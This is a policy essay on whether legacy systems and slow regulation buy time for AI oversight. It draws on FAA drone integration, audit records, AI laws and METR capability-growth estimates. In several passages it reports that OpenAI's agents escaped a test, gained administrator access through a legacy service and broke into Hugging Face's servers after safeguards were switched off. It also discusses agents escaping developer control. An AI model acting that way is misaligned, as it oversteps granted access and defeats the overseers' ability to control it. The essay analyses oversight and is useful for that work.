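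The military evidence therefore supports part of the reassuring view. Old systems and engineering problems slow some of the most dangerous uses of AI, even without a civil regulator. They slow weapons that act alone more than software that advises people on whom to attack. Governments also have a strong reason to remove the delay when they think they are losing a war.

### Old systems are easier to damage than to use

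Before Maria's bank can safely let an agent change addresses, someone has to discover the hidden rule about landlords' insurance. Work like this can delay the bank for years, because a lawful user has to get every record right. A criminal who wants to shut down the mortgage system does not need to know the rule. An attacker may need only one weakness and may not care what else breaks, so the same system can delay the attack by as little as an afternoon.

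Owners of old systems often leave known weaknesses unfixed because they are afraid to change the systems. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack spread through hospitals in England, mostly through computers that lacked a security update Microsoft had released two months earlier. The National Audit Office, which audits the British government, reported that the attack led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. In the United States, GAO found in 2025 that seven of the 11 federal systems most in need of modernization had known security vulnerabilities. Certification can make this problem worse if an owner needs a new approval for every repair.

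An old component also played a part at OpenAI, where in June the agents gained administrator access to an internal service through what the company calls a "legacy" part of it. But they found flaws in newer software too, so replacing everything old would not have stopped them.

Some old systems are safer because attackers cannot reach them. Until 2019 the U.S. Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a system for sending nuclear orders, and an officer in charge of it pointed out that nobody can hack a machine without an internet address. A bank's mainframe may have some of the same protection if outsiders cannot connect to it directly, but the bank gives up part of it when it builds a connector for its own agents.

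## Whether the time gained was used to build oversight

When old systems and slow approvals hold a technology back, oversight improves only if people use the extra time to build it. Congress told the FAA to integrate drones nearly 15 years ago. Federal auditors have checked the agency's work repeatedly, so there is a good record of how it used the time.

### A license plate for drones

The most visible result is Remote ID, which the FAA calls a "digital license plate". The FAA proposed it in December 2019 and issued the final rule in January 2021. According to GAO's *Drones* (2024), a drone with built-in Remote ID broadcasts an identification number, its own position and its operator's. Owners of older drones can add a module that broadcasts the takeoff point instead of the operator's position.

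Anyone nearby with a suitable phone or receiver can pick up a drone's identification signal, but it does not include the owner's name. To get the name, police need the FAA's registration database, which is not public. In early 2024 they had to ask one of 25 FAA agents, who also helped investigate drug smuggling by air. The agents typically replied within 48 hours, but most small drones land within an hour. All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO asked said they needed the information in real time.

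Police could still have used the Remote ID signal to find the operator in person, but the local agencies GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID. GAO also noted that some may lack the equipment to read it. The FAA was building a way for authorized users to search its database, and the Department of Homeland Security was building an app to connect to it. The FAA had not started testing its part because there was no app to test it with, and neither agency had a timeline.

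GAO reports that the FAA had built its search tool by January 2026 and, at a conference that March, showed police how to look up registrations. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, chose not to take part and has no direct access. GAO still lists its recommendation on the Homeland Security app as open.

The FAA originally wanted drones to also send their positions over the internet, so that people outside radio range could see them. It dropped this from the final rule after running into unexpected difficulties. Drone companies told GAO that advanced flights need live, networked data like this. In May 2026 the FAA said its rule for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) would provide a way forward, so this part of oversight now depends on the delayed rule.

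Remote ID has improved oversight of drones, and most AI agents have nothing like it. But the rule alone was not enough for police to benefit, and about five years passed before the FAA could show them a quick way to find a drone's owner.

### Standards and flight data

The FAA and industry also made some progress on standards for detect-and-avoid equipment. In December 2022 the standards body RTCA published minimum requirements for a collision avoidance system that the FAA hopes to use on small drones. The system needs a way for drones to exchange data with each other, but FAA officials told GAO that they had no long-term plan for one of the main methods being considered and were leaving it to industry.

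Drone companies still have no common standards for testing and using this equipment. FAA staff therefore have to assess each BVLOS waiver application individually, which takes time they could spend writing the standards.

The FAA's partnership programs recorded more than 156,000 flights, but the Inspector General found in 2025 that the agency had not combined the data from its offices. According to McNabb, the data were of limited use for writing rules, and manual entry left them open to errors. The FAA's rulemaking team also decided that it no longer needed data on social and economic benefits, although collecting them was one of the program's goals. Unmanned Airspace reports that the auditors recommended a single searchable database and that the FAA planned to carry out all their recommendations by the end of May 2026.

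The FAA learned something from these flights, and it cited the North Texas trial of UTM, the traffic system for drones, in its proposed BVLOS rule. But it has been slow to learn from its own decisions. In 2023 GAO found that the agency had no formal process for drawing lessons from its drone programs and waiver reviews. The FAA wrote one in April 2024. Nearly two years later, it was analyzing lessons that applicants submitted through a website, but not the data from its own waiver reviews.

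### The missing strategy

GAO's *Drones* (2023) also found that the FAA had no complete strategy for integrating drones. The FAA's planning documents partly covered four of the seven elements GAO looked for in a good strategy and left out the other three. The documents listed what the agency was doing but not the goals it was trying to reach, which makes it hard to tell whether the work is on track.

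This was one of several audits that found gaps in the FAA's planning or use of data. In 2020, GAO had told the agency to make better use of data from its drone test sites. An Inspector General's audit, *Opportunities Exist for FAA To Strengthen Its Review and Oversight Processes* (2018), found that the FAA had inspected few drone operators and lacked the data to identify which posed the most risk.

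| Year | Auditor | What the FAA lacked | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Inspector General | Inspections of most operators, and data to target them | FAA agreed at least partly with all eight recommendations |
| 2020 | GAO | A plan for analyzing test-site data | FAA took steps to carry out the recommendation |
| 2023 | GAO | A complete strategy | Still open in March 2026 |
| 2023 | GAO | A formal process for learning lessons | Written in 2024, but not fully in use in March 2026 |
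| 2025 | Inspector General | Combined flight data | FAA planned to finish by May 31, 2026 |
| 2026 | GAO | Milestones for drones to communicate with other aircraft | Transportation Department agreed to set them |

In March 2026 the FAA said the Transportation Secretary's office was reviewing a revised strategy. The FAA's *Drone Normalization* (2026) sets out goals for 2026 to 2030, but few are specific enough for an auditor to check. One goal is to create a specialized inspector workforce for drones, eight years after the Inspector General found that inspections were rare.

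The FAA also left a gap between the two phases of BEYOND, its program for testing complex drone flights. The first phase had ended by 2025. In *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*, Daleo (2026) reported in late August that the agency would select eight state, local, tribal or territorial governments for the second. These governments will work on harder problems, such as flights at airports and across borders, and the FAA has changed how it measures their performance.

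### What the safety record can show

Someone who favors delay could reply that drones have been safe despite the auditors' criticism of planning. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, told GAO that it had opened 37 investigations of drone incidents in the United States between 2006 and October 2024. Five of them involved a collision between a drone and a crewed aircraft, a low number for a country with more than a million drones.

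But the number of collisions is uncertain. In June 2026 a JetBlue pilot approaching New York's Kennedy airport reported hitting a drone. The airline found "no damage or evidence of a collision", according to the South China Morning Post's *Passenger jet reports striking drone approaching JFK airport to land* (2026). Radar also often misses small drones. AVweb's *FAA Needs Better Drone-Safety Plans* describes an earlier GAO report which concluded that such gaps made it hard for the FAA to assess how safe small drones were. The total number of flights is also unknown because most operators do not have to report theirs, so nobody can calculate a reliable accident rate.

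Even a perfect count of accidents would be weak evidence about the effect of delay. Most drone flights were never held up, because the FAA has allowed routine flights within the operator's sight since 2016. Those flights may be safe more because the drones are small, limited to 400 feet and visible to their operators than because the BVLOS rule took so long. The flights that the FAA did hold up caused few accidents partly because few of them took place.

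The best evidence would come from BVLOS flights without a human observer, but BEYOND had recorded fewer than 763 of these at the time of the audit. Even if none of them had an accident, the FAA could be 95 percent confident only that the accident rate was below about 1 in 250 flights, by the statistical rule of three. At that rate, a company making 1,000 deliveries a day could have about four accidents a day.

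To show that delay made drones safer, researchers would need to compare the United States with a similar country that admitted them sooner, or show that the FAA used the time to prevent particular accidents. The FAA may well have prevented some, for example by rejecting a dangerous plan, but it doesn't analyze its waiver reviews, so it will have trouble proving this.

### How delay can undo itself

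A long delay also creates pressure to end it, and that can make reviews hasty even if the delay was meant to allow careful ones. Suppose an office receives 120 applications a month and can review 100. After two years it has a backlog of 480. If a minister then orders the office to clear the backlog in six months with the same staff, it will have to review 200 a month, and its reviewers will have half as long for each one.

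By 2018, the FAA had a backlog of drone operators waiting for permission to fly in airspace with crewed aircraft. It had also turned down 73 percent of requests for waivers to make riskier flights, often because applicants gave too little information. The Inspector General warned that slow reviews could lead more operators to fly without permission. Those operators would not be subject to the conditions the FAA sets for approved flights, and the agency would learn nothing from their flights.

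Companies can also lobby for a faster process. In 2025 Robbins, speaking for the drone industry, reminded Congress that 39 months had passed since an advisory committee delivered its recommendations for the BVLOS rule. In an executive order that June, *Unleashing American Drone Dominance* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump said the country had to build its own drone industry to reduce its reliance on foreign suppliers. The FAA now similarly argues that companies might otherwise move their investments abroad.

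The order also directed the FAA to use AI in its waiver reviews to find similar past cases and recommend consistent safety conditions. The tools were also supposed to identify types of flight with enough safety data for the FAA to replace individual waivers with a general rule. This could improve oversight as well as speed, since it is close to the analysis GAO had been asking for. But GAO's March 2026 update suggests that the FAA introduced faster processing before the analysis.

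Pressure can therefore help oversight when it comes with specific tasks. The order gave the FAA 30 days to set measures of BVLOS safety and 240 days to publish an updated roadmap for integrating drones. CSIS argues that American leadership in autonomous aviation depends on getting the safety design right, so competition does not have to favor weaker rules either. But impatient politicians may set deadlines without considering whether the overseers are ready.

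### New powers over AI companies

Governments and outside evaluators gained several ways to oversee AI in 2025 and 2026. The most important new powers are in Europe. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, three weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Since that date, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their developers, The Next Web reported in August 2026.

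California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's governor signed a similar law that December. Both laws give officials a better chance of finding out what companies are doing, but neither makes a company wait for approval before it releases a model.

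Outside evaluators also saw more of what happens inside AI companies. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI and used Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions prevent readers from checking METR's reasoning.

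Such access usually depends on the company's consent. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says they broke its policies on sensitive information and that the firings were unrelated to raising safety concerns. It is unclear from the public evidence who is right. The researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety, which would make an evaluator's job harder.

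Congress has not yet passed a law regulating the most advanced models, but its members had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main sponsor or status | How it differs from the others |
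|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Places government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

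The MONITOR Act comes closest to the way the FAA certifies aircraft. But a rule about releasing models would not by itself cover a model that a company uses only internally, like the one that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would have a better chance of noticing such a model, but most of that proposal's measures would start 18 months after it passed, which would be mid-2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027.

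### What governments and companies weakened

Oversight also weakened. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration argued that heavy regulation and differing state rules would hold back American companies competing with China. The drone order also cited foreign competition, but it directed an existing regulator to finish its rules, whereas the federal government opposed state AI laws without having comparable rules of its own.

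The European Union gained its powers over general-purpose models and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems in the same summer. The Commission can therefore question a model's developer before the high-risk duties apply to a company that uses the model to screen job applicants.

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened one of the best-known voluntary commitments by dropping its promises to pause unilaterally. In its safety policy, first published in 2023, the company had said it would pause training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also said that the science of testing models could not yet show clearly enough when they became dangerous, and that governments had been slow to act. Under its new policy,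 the company publishes safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

The argument about competitors has some merit. A company that pauses alone may lose the customers and researchers that let it influence the rest of the industry, and the public gains little time if a rival builds the same model a few months later. But every leading developer could make the same argument, and then none would pause. The old commitment also gave Anthropic's staff a reason to finish the safeguards before the model, regardless of what competitors did. The new reports may help outsiders, but they do not create extra time.

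The Center for AI Safety says more than 1,000 people had signed a statement it organized by late November. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and the center cites the February change as evidence. Anthropic's decision is understandable if no government will make its competitors stop too. But it shows that a voluntary pause offers little protection, because the company can withdraw the promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

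### Who had the duty and the means

The FAA had a clear duty to use its time well and the power to refuse unsafe flights, and auditors kept checking whether it had done what it promised. It mainly lacked staff and money for planning. No AI overseer has had both that duty and that power for as long.

| Who could use the time | Duty to oversee | Means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA, for drones | Ordered by Congress in 2012 | Can refuse flights, demand information and punish pilots | Too few staff for standards and long-term planning |
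| European Commission, for general-purpose AI | Set by the AI Act | Can demand information, test models and impose fines | Has had enforcement powers only since August 2026 |
| U.S. Commerce Department, for advanced AI | No duty to approve models | Tests models under voluntary agreements | Cannot block a release |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Government research body | Has public funding and technical staff | Cannot force companies to give it access |
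| AI companies | Some duties under state and European law | Have the models, the records and most of the money | Lose time to competitors if they slow down |
| METR | None | Has technical expertise | Depends on companies for access |

AI companies have the most knowledge and money but also the strongest reasons to hurry. Public bodies have less reason to hurry, but most cannot demand what they need. The Commission is the main exception, and several serious incidents were already waiting when it began enforcement.

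AI overseers have still achieved a good deal in a short time. The EU gave the Commission enforcement powers over general-purpose models two years after the start of its AI Act, while police waited about five years for a quick way to use Remote ID. Incidents may have mattered more than the time available. The Hugging Face attack led to investigations in Europe and California, and the SAFE AI Act's liability rule would cover the same kind of harm. If overseers act mainly after something goes wrong, a few years of delay without incidents may lead to less oversight than one widely reported accident.

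A new American regulator could also repeat the FAA's experience. If Congress required approval for each advanced model but provided only enough staff to process the applications, nobody would be free to write common standards, and the regulator would have to judge every model individually. The backlog would grow, and companies would warn that China was catching up. A later president could then order the regulator to approve models faster.

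## Whether the delay is long enough for the speed of AI progress

The argument's fifth premise is that the delay is long relative to the speed of AI progress, and forecasters disagree about both. Police waited about five years for a quick way to look up a drone's owner, and drones changed little in that time, but a regulator that spent five years preparing for AI agents would face very different agents at the end.

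### The case for decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case that AI will take decades to transform society. They describe four stages, each with its own speed limit: invention, innovation, and two stages of diffusion, in which people learn to use the products and then organizations and laws adapt. The last stage is the hardest to predict because it often needs many parties to agree. In a guide to the thesis in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks.

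Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. Governments and companies therefore have many chances to step in, and the speed of development matters less. They say this would remain true even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the AI. For example, a more capable model would still be limited by a hospital's budget or a bank's contract with its card company.

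Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis does not depend on AI progress slowing down. When many readers came to agree with it after the disappointing release of GPT-5 in 2025, the two told them that the release was a bad reason to agree, and that a breakthrough the next day would be an equally bad reason to disagree. Their position is consistent, but it means that a benchmark result can hardly count as evidence against it.

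Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence is the record of adoption. Only a quarter of American employers were using AI in late 2026, and many of them used it lightly. They also point to Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of AI through 2026. They write that its predictions about the technology were "eerily accurate", but those about its effects on society mostly were not, as Kokotajlo has acknowledged.

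### What the critics answer

One objection is that AI can do the integration work itself. Claude has already done some, converting half a million lines of code in 11 days. How much this shortens a delay depends on how much of the delay is engineering. Suppose a bank needs 30 months to give an agent access, 20 for engineering and 10 for approvals and contracts. If AI makes the engineering ten times faster, the total falls to 12 months, but even instant engineering would leave the 10 months of approvals and contracts.

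In this example, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a better model leaves part of the delay in place. But the bank's delay has shrunk by more than half without any change in the law, and people counting on 30 months would have much less time than they expected.

The other objection is that a technology can be dangerous long before it is common. By early August 1945 the United States had built three nuclear bombs, too few to show up in any survey of adoption. The same could be true of an AI model that only one company has. We can learn little about the dangers of that model from slow adoption by hospitals and banks.

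Some critics add that AI may soon speed up its own development, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The blogger Scott Alexander treats this as central to the dispute. He and Kokotajlo helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discuss recursive self-improvement, because they think the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems would remain.

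The critics became more confident in 2026. In November, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a naive extrapolation put full self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck. He allowed that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear. By contrast, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that Kapoor was not surprised that month to see the latest models fall short on open-ended work.

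In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* noted that experts were divided on whether the lag between what AI can do and what people use it for will persist.

Narayanan and Kapoor say their thesis has two largely separate parts, and that a reader can accept one without the other. The economic part is that better AI will not overcome the barriers to adoption. The safety part is that people can control AI without first solving alignment (the problem of making an AI system's goals match what its developers intend), and that controlling AI does not look especially hard.

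The economic part has held up fairly well, apart from the speed of some software projects. The safety part looks weaker after a year in which agents at OpenAI got out of a test and into another company's servers. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI had switched off safeguards and ignored warnings, so it failed through lack of effort, not lack of scientific knowledge. That is fair, but the argument for delay depends on people making that effort.

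### How much an agent changes during the wait

Suppose an agent's ability on some measure doubles every *d* months. A wait of *L* months then contains *L*/*d* doublings, so the agent that finally gets access will be this many times as able as the one that overseers first reviewed:

2^(*L*/*d*)

The FAA took an average of about 30 months to certify drone delivery companies before it sped up the process, and about 7 months afterward. If AI agents' ability doubles every 6 months, it doubles five times in 30 months, making them 32 times as able. In 7 months, they become about 2.2 times as able.

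The formula applies when a system's owner admits whatever model the supplier currently offers, which is how most hosted agents work. An owner that admits only the version it reviewed avoids the problem but ends up with an old model.

METR publishes the most widely used estimate of *d*. Its measure, the time horizon, is based on how long people need to complete the tasks that an agent can do. METR (2026) found that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. More recent estimates of the doubling time are shorter. Newsroom America gives four months for the plot that METR replaced in November 2026, and METR's update that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives about 3.6 months.

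| Doubling time | After 7 months | After 12 months | After 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2 times | 3.3 times | 20 times |
| 6 months | 2.2 times | 4 times | 32 times |
| 4 months | 3.4 times | 8 times | 181 times |
| 3.6 months | 3.8 times | 10 times | 323 times |

The choice of doubling time makes little difference over a short wait, but over 30 months the slowest and fastest assumptions give task lengths that differ by a factor of 16. An agent that could do tasks that take a person one hour at the start would, by the end, do tasks that take 20 hours on the slowest assumption and eight working weeks on the fastest.

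The formula stops being useful over much longer periods. The FAA's modernization projects can take more than 12 years on average, and doubling every 6 months for 12 years would multiply a one-hour task by about 17 million, to nearly 2,000 years. That figure isn't believable, but there is no reliable alternative, so an overseer planning for agents 12 years from now is mostly guessing.

A longer wait therefore gives overseers more time but makes their early work less relevant. The extra time closes the gap between overseers and agents only if oversight improves faster than the agents do. Suppose the overseers' ability to check agents doubles every 12 months while the agents' ability doubles every 6. After two years the overseers are 4 times as capable and the agents 16 times, so the overseers have fallen behind by a factor of 4. After four years they have fallen behind by a factor of 16.

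Some kinds of oversight do not have to keep up with AI progress. A bank's $500 limit on an agent's payments works as well on a strong model as on a weak one, provided the strong one cannot find a way around it. But a pharmacist who reads every order has a harder job as the orders become more numerous and complicated. An institution that expects a long wait would do better to use the time to set up limits, logs and off switches than to learn how one model behaves.

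### What the time horizon measures

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organization makes the estimate. METR pays skilled professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs each AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50 percent chance of success.

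An agent's time horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster. An agent with a two-hour horizon may also succeed much more or less than half the time on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

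"Thirty-two times as able" therefore means only that the agent can do tasks that take people 32 times as long, not that it is 32 times as intelligent, useful or dangerous. Equal multiples also do not represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

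The time horizons of the newest models are also very uncertain. The people METR hired had done only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, so METR had to estimate how long the rest would take a person. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the formula uses only the doubling time, so this problem has little effect on it. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals,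 a bias that remains untested.

Forecasters have found the measure hard to predict. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, guessed that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called that forecast much too conservative, even though she had allowed for faster progress when she made it. Claude Opus 4.5 had been at about five hours in January, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, was at about 12. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, so the exact size of the jump means little.

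### Real work is messier

A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are unlike most jobs. They are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have answers that a computer can check. METR says its horizons are closer to what a new hire or an outside contractor could do than to what someone who knows the project could do, and that agents do worse on messier tasks. Maria Lopez's change of address, for example, was difficult because only experienced clerks knew the important rule.

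METR's November update included some tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark trend with data that OpenAI and Google have published on work inside the two companies. Extrapolating from benchmarks, he gets a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80 percent success rate for the best models on September 1. The company data imply that agents were 80 percent reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the benchmark figure is 133 and 177 times as long. When Naam compares the same models, the gap narrows to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more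 slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

Critics told Naam that Anthropic might be well ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the tasks in the data might have been impossible. A few months is also a short period for estimating a trend. Still, the internal data come from the kind of work the argument is about, and they suggest that the doubling times in the table are too short for ordinary jobs. If the true doubling time for messy work is 12 months, ability grows less than sixfold during a 30-month wait.

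This supports Narayanan and Kapoor on hospitals and banks, which need an agent to be right nearly every time. It is less reassuring about attackers, who can often try again. An agent that succeeds at breaking into a system only 5 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of getting in at least once in 50 independent attempts, if nobody stops it. A model can therefore be too unreliable to use in a pharmacy for years and still do harm elsewhere.

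### Faster progress at Anthropic

The pace of AI progress may be rising. In a November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate concerns well-specified tasks, so it has the same limitation as the time horizon.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent more than 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, so one year brought roughly as much progress as two years at the earlier rate. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up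 were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. He also reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI assistance. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic's redactions keep readers from fully checking these conclusions.

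Over a long wait, even a modest speed-up matters a great deal. Doubling the pace halves *d*, which squares the factor in the formula.

| Speed-up | Growth over 30 months, if ability used to double every 6 months |
|---|---|
| None | 32 times |
| 1.3 times | 91 times |
| 1.4 times | 128 times |
| 2 times | 1,024 times |
| 3 times | 32,768 times |

These are illustrations, not forecasts. METR's finding is about an index of benchmarks, so it cannot be applied directly to time horizons, and a company is unlikely to sustain a threefold speed-up for 30 months without meeting an obstacle. Even so, the plausible range for one company's pace means a several-hundredfold range in what an overseer should prepare for.

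Overseers may also recognize a change late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this view on November 5, nearly four months later. At METR's latest doubling time, the best models' time horizon would have doubled in that period. METR had unusually good access for an outside evaluator, so most governments would have noticed later still.

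### Drones changed more slowly

Drones improved much more slowly over the same years. The Phantom 4, a popular consumer drone that DJI released in March 2016, could fly for up to 28 minutes. DJI's Mavic 4 Pro, released in May 2025, could fly for up to 51 minutes. At that rate, flight time doubles about every ten and a half years, and a drone at the end of 2026 would fly between two and three times as long as one in February 2012, when Congress ordered the FAA to integrate drones into national airspace.

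Flight time is only one measure, and it depends on batteries, which improve slowly. Cameras and software improved much faster, and some drones can now avoid other aircraft without a pilot's help. The weight limit in the proposed BVLOS rule is also 24 times the limit in the small-drone rule. But detecting aircraft that do not broadcast their position was the hardest problem in 2012 and still was in 2026.

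Drone companies often complained that the rules were holding back technology that was ready, but most of BEYOND's lead participants still relied on observers even with the FAA's cooperation.

The FAA could be late without its work going out of date. An advisory committee delivered its recommendations on drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) in March 2022, and the FAA could still base its August 2025 proposal on them. A committee that advised on AI in March 2022 would have been writing eight months before the release of ChatGPT, and its advice on agents would have been of little use 41 months later.

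The FAA's delay was therefore long compared with the speed at which drones developed, as the fifth premise requires. Nearly 15 years was enough time to set up working oversight of drones, but the FAA still did not finish. An AI overseer that worked at the same pace would not have the same excuse for reusing old plans.

### The average delay and the shortest delay

So far *L* has stood for one delay, but AI agents affect the world by many routes, each with its own delay. The kind of harm determines which delay matters.

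Suppose agents could reach four places, and overseers need 48 months to learn to prevent accidents in all of them. Until then, agents cause one ordinary accident, such as a wrong payment or a lost file, per month in each place they have reached.

| Route | Delay | Accidents in the first 48 months |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital's ordering system | 48 months | 0 |
| A bank's payment system | 30 months | 18 |
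| Public websites | 6 months | 42 |
| Inside the company that develops the agent | 0 | 48 |

The total is 108 accidents. Without any delay it would have been 192, so delay prevented 84. That is also the average delay of 21 months multiplied by the four routes. Each extra month of average delay therefore prevents some ordinary accidents, whichever routes it falls on, until oversight is ready. If one route had far more accidents than the others, its delay would count for more in the average.

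If an agent can cause a catastrophe, such as shutting down a country's power grid, someone who wants to use it for that needs only one of the four routes, and one was open from the first day. The same is true if the danger comes from an agent trying to escape its developer's control. The 21-month average offers no protection in either case because the shortest delay is zero.

Adding two years to the hospital's delay would raise the average delay to 27 months but leave the shortest at zero. Delaying the company's own use by six months would raise the average by only a month and a half, but nobody could use the agent for anything during that time. After that, public websites would open too, so any further delay would have to cover both routes.

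The distinction is less sharp if the catastrophe would be a pure accident. Each open route then adds a little to the risk, so closing three of the four helps. If every route carried the same small monthly chance of disaster, the delays in the table would cut the total risk by a little under half, as they did for ordinary accidents. But the routes are unlikely to be equally risky, because the developer's own computers run the newest models, often in large numbers and sometimes with fewer safeguards.

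OpenAI's use of its own agents gives an idea of how much happens on that route. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) describes them as an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers use agents throughout the day, often several at once, while people still set the priorities and decide whether to deploy a system. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, before some of the hospital delays in this example would end.

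Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably count this internal use as deployment. Their claim that risk arises at deployment would still hold, but this kind of deployment would come with almost no delay, so society would not get the time they expect it to have. A government that wanted that time would have to create it, for example by requiring tests before a company uses a new model on its own research.

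A catastrophe also requires more than access. Someone who wanted to release a dangerous virus would need a laboratory, materials and practical skill as well as an AI model. Each of these takes time to obtain, and a DNA supplier can refuse an order no matter which model helped write it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend strengthening such defenses, an approach they call resilience. Such defenses delay a step that several routes to an attack share, which helps more than the same delay on only one route. An attack conducted entirely by computer has fewer such steps, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face spread through its servers in less than a day.
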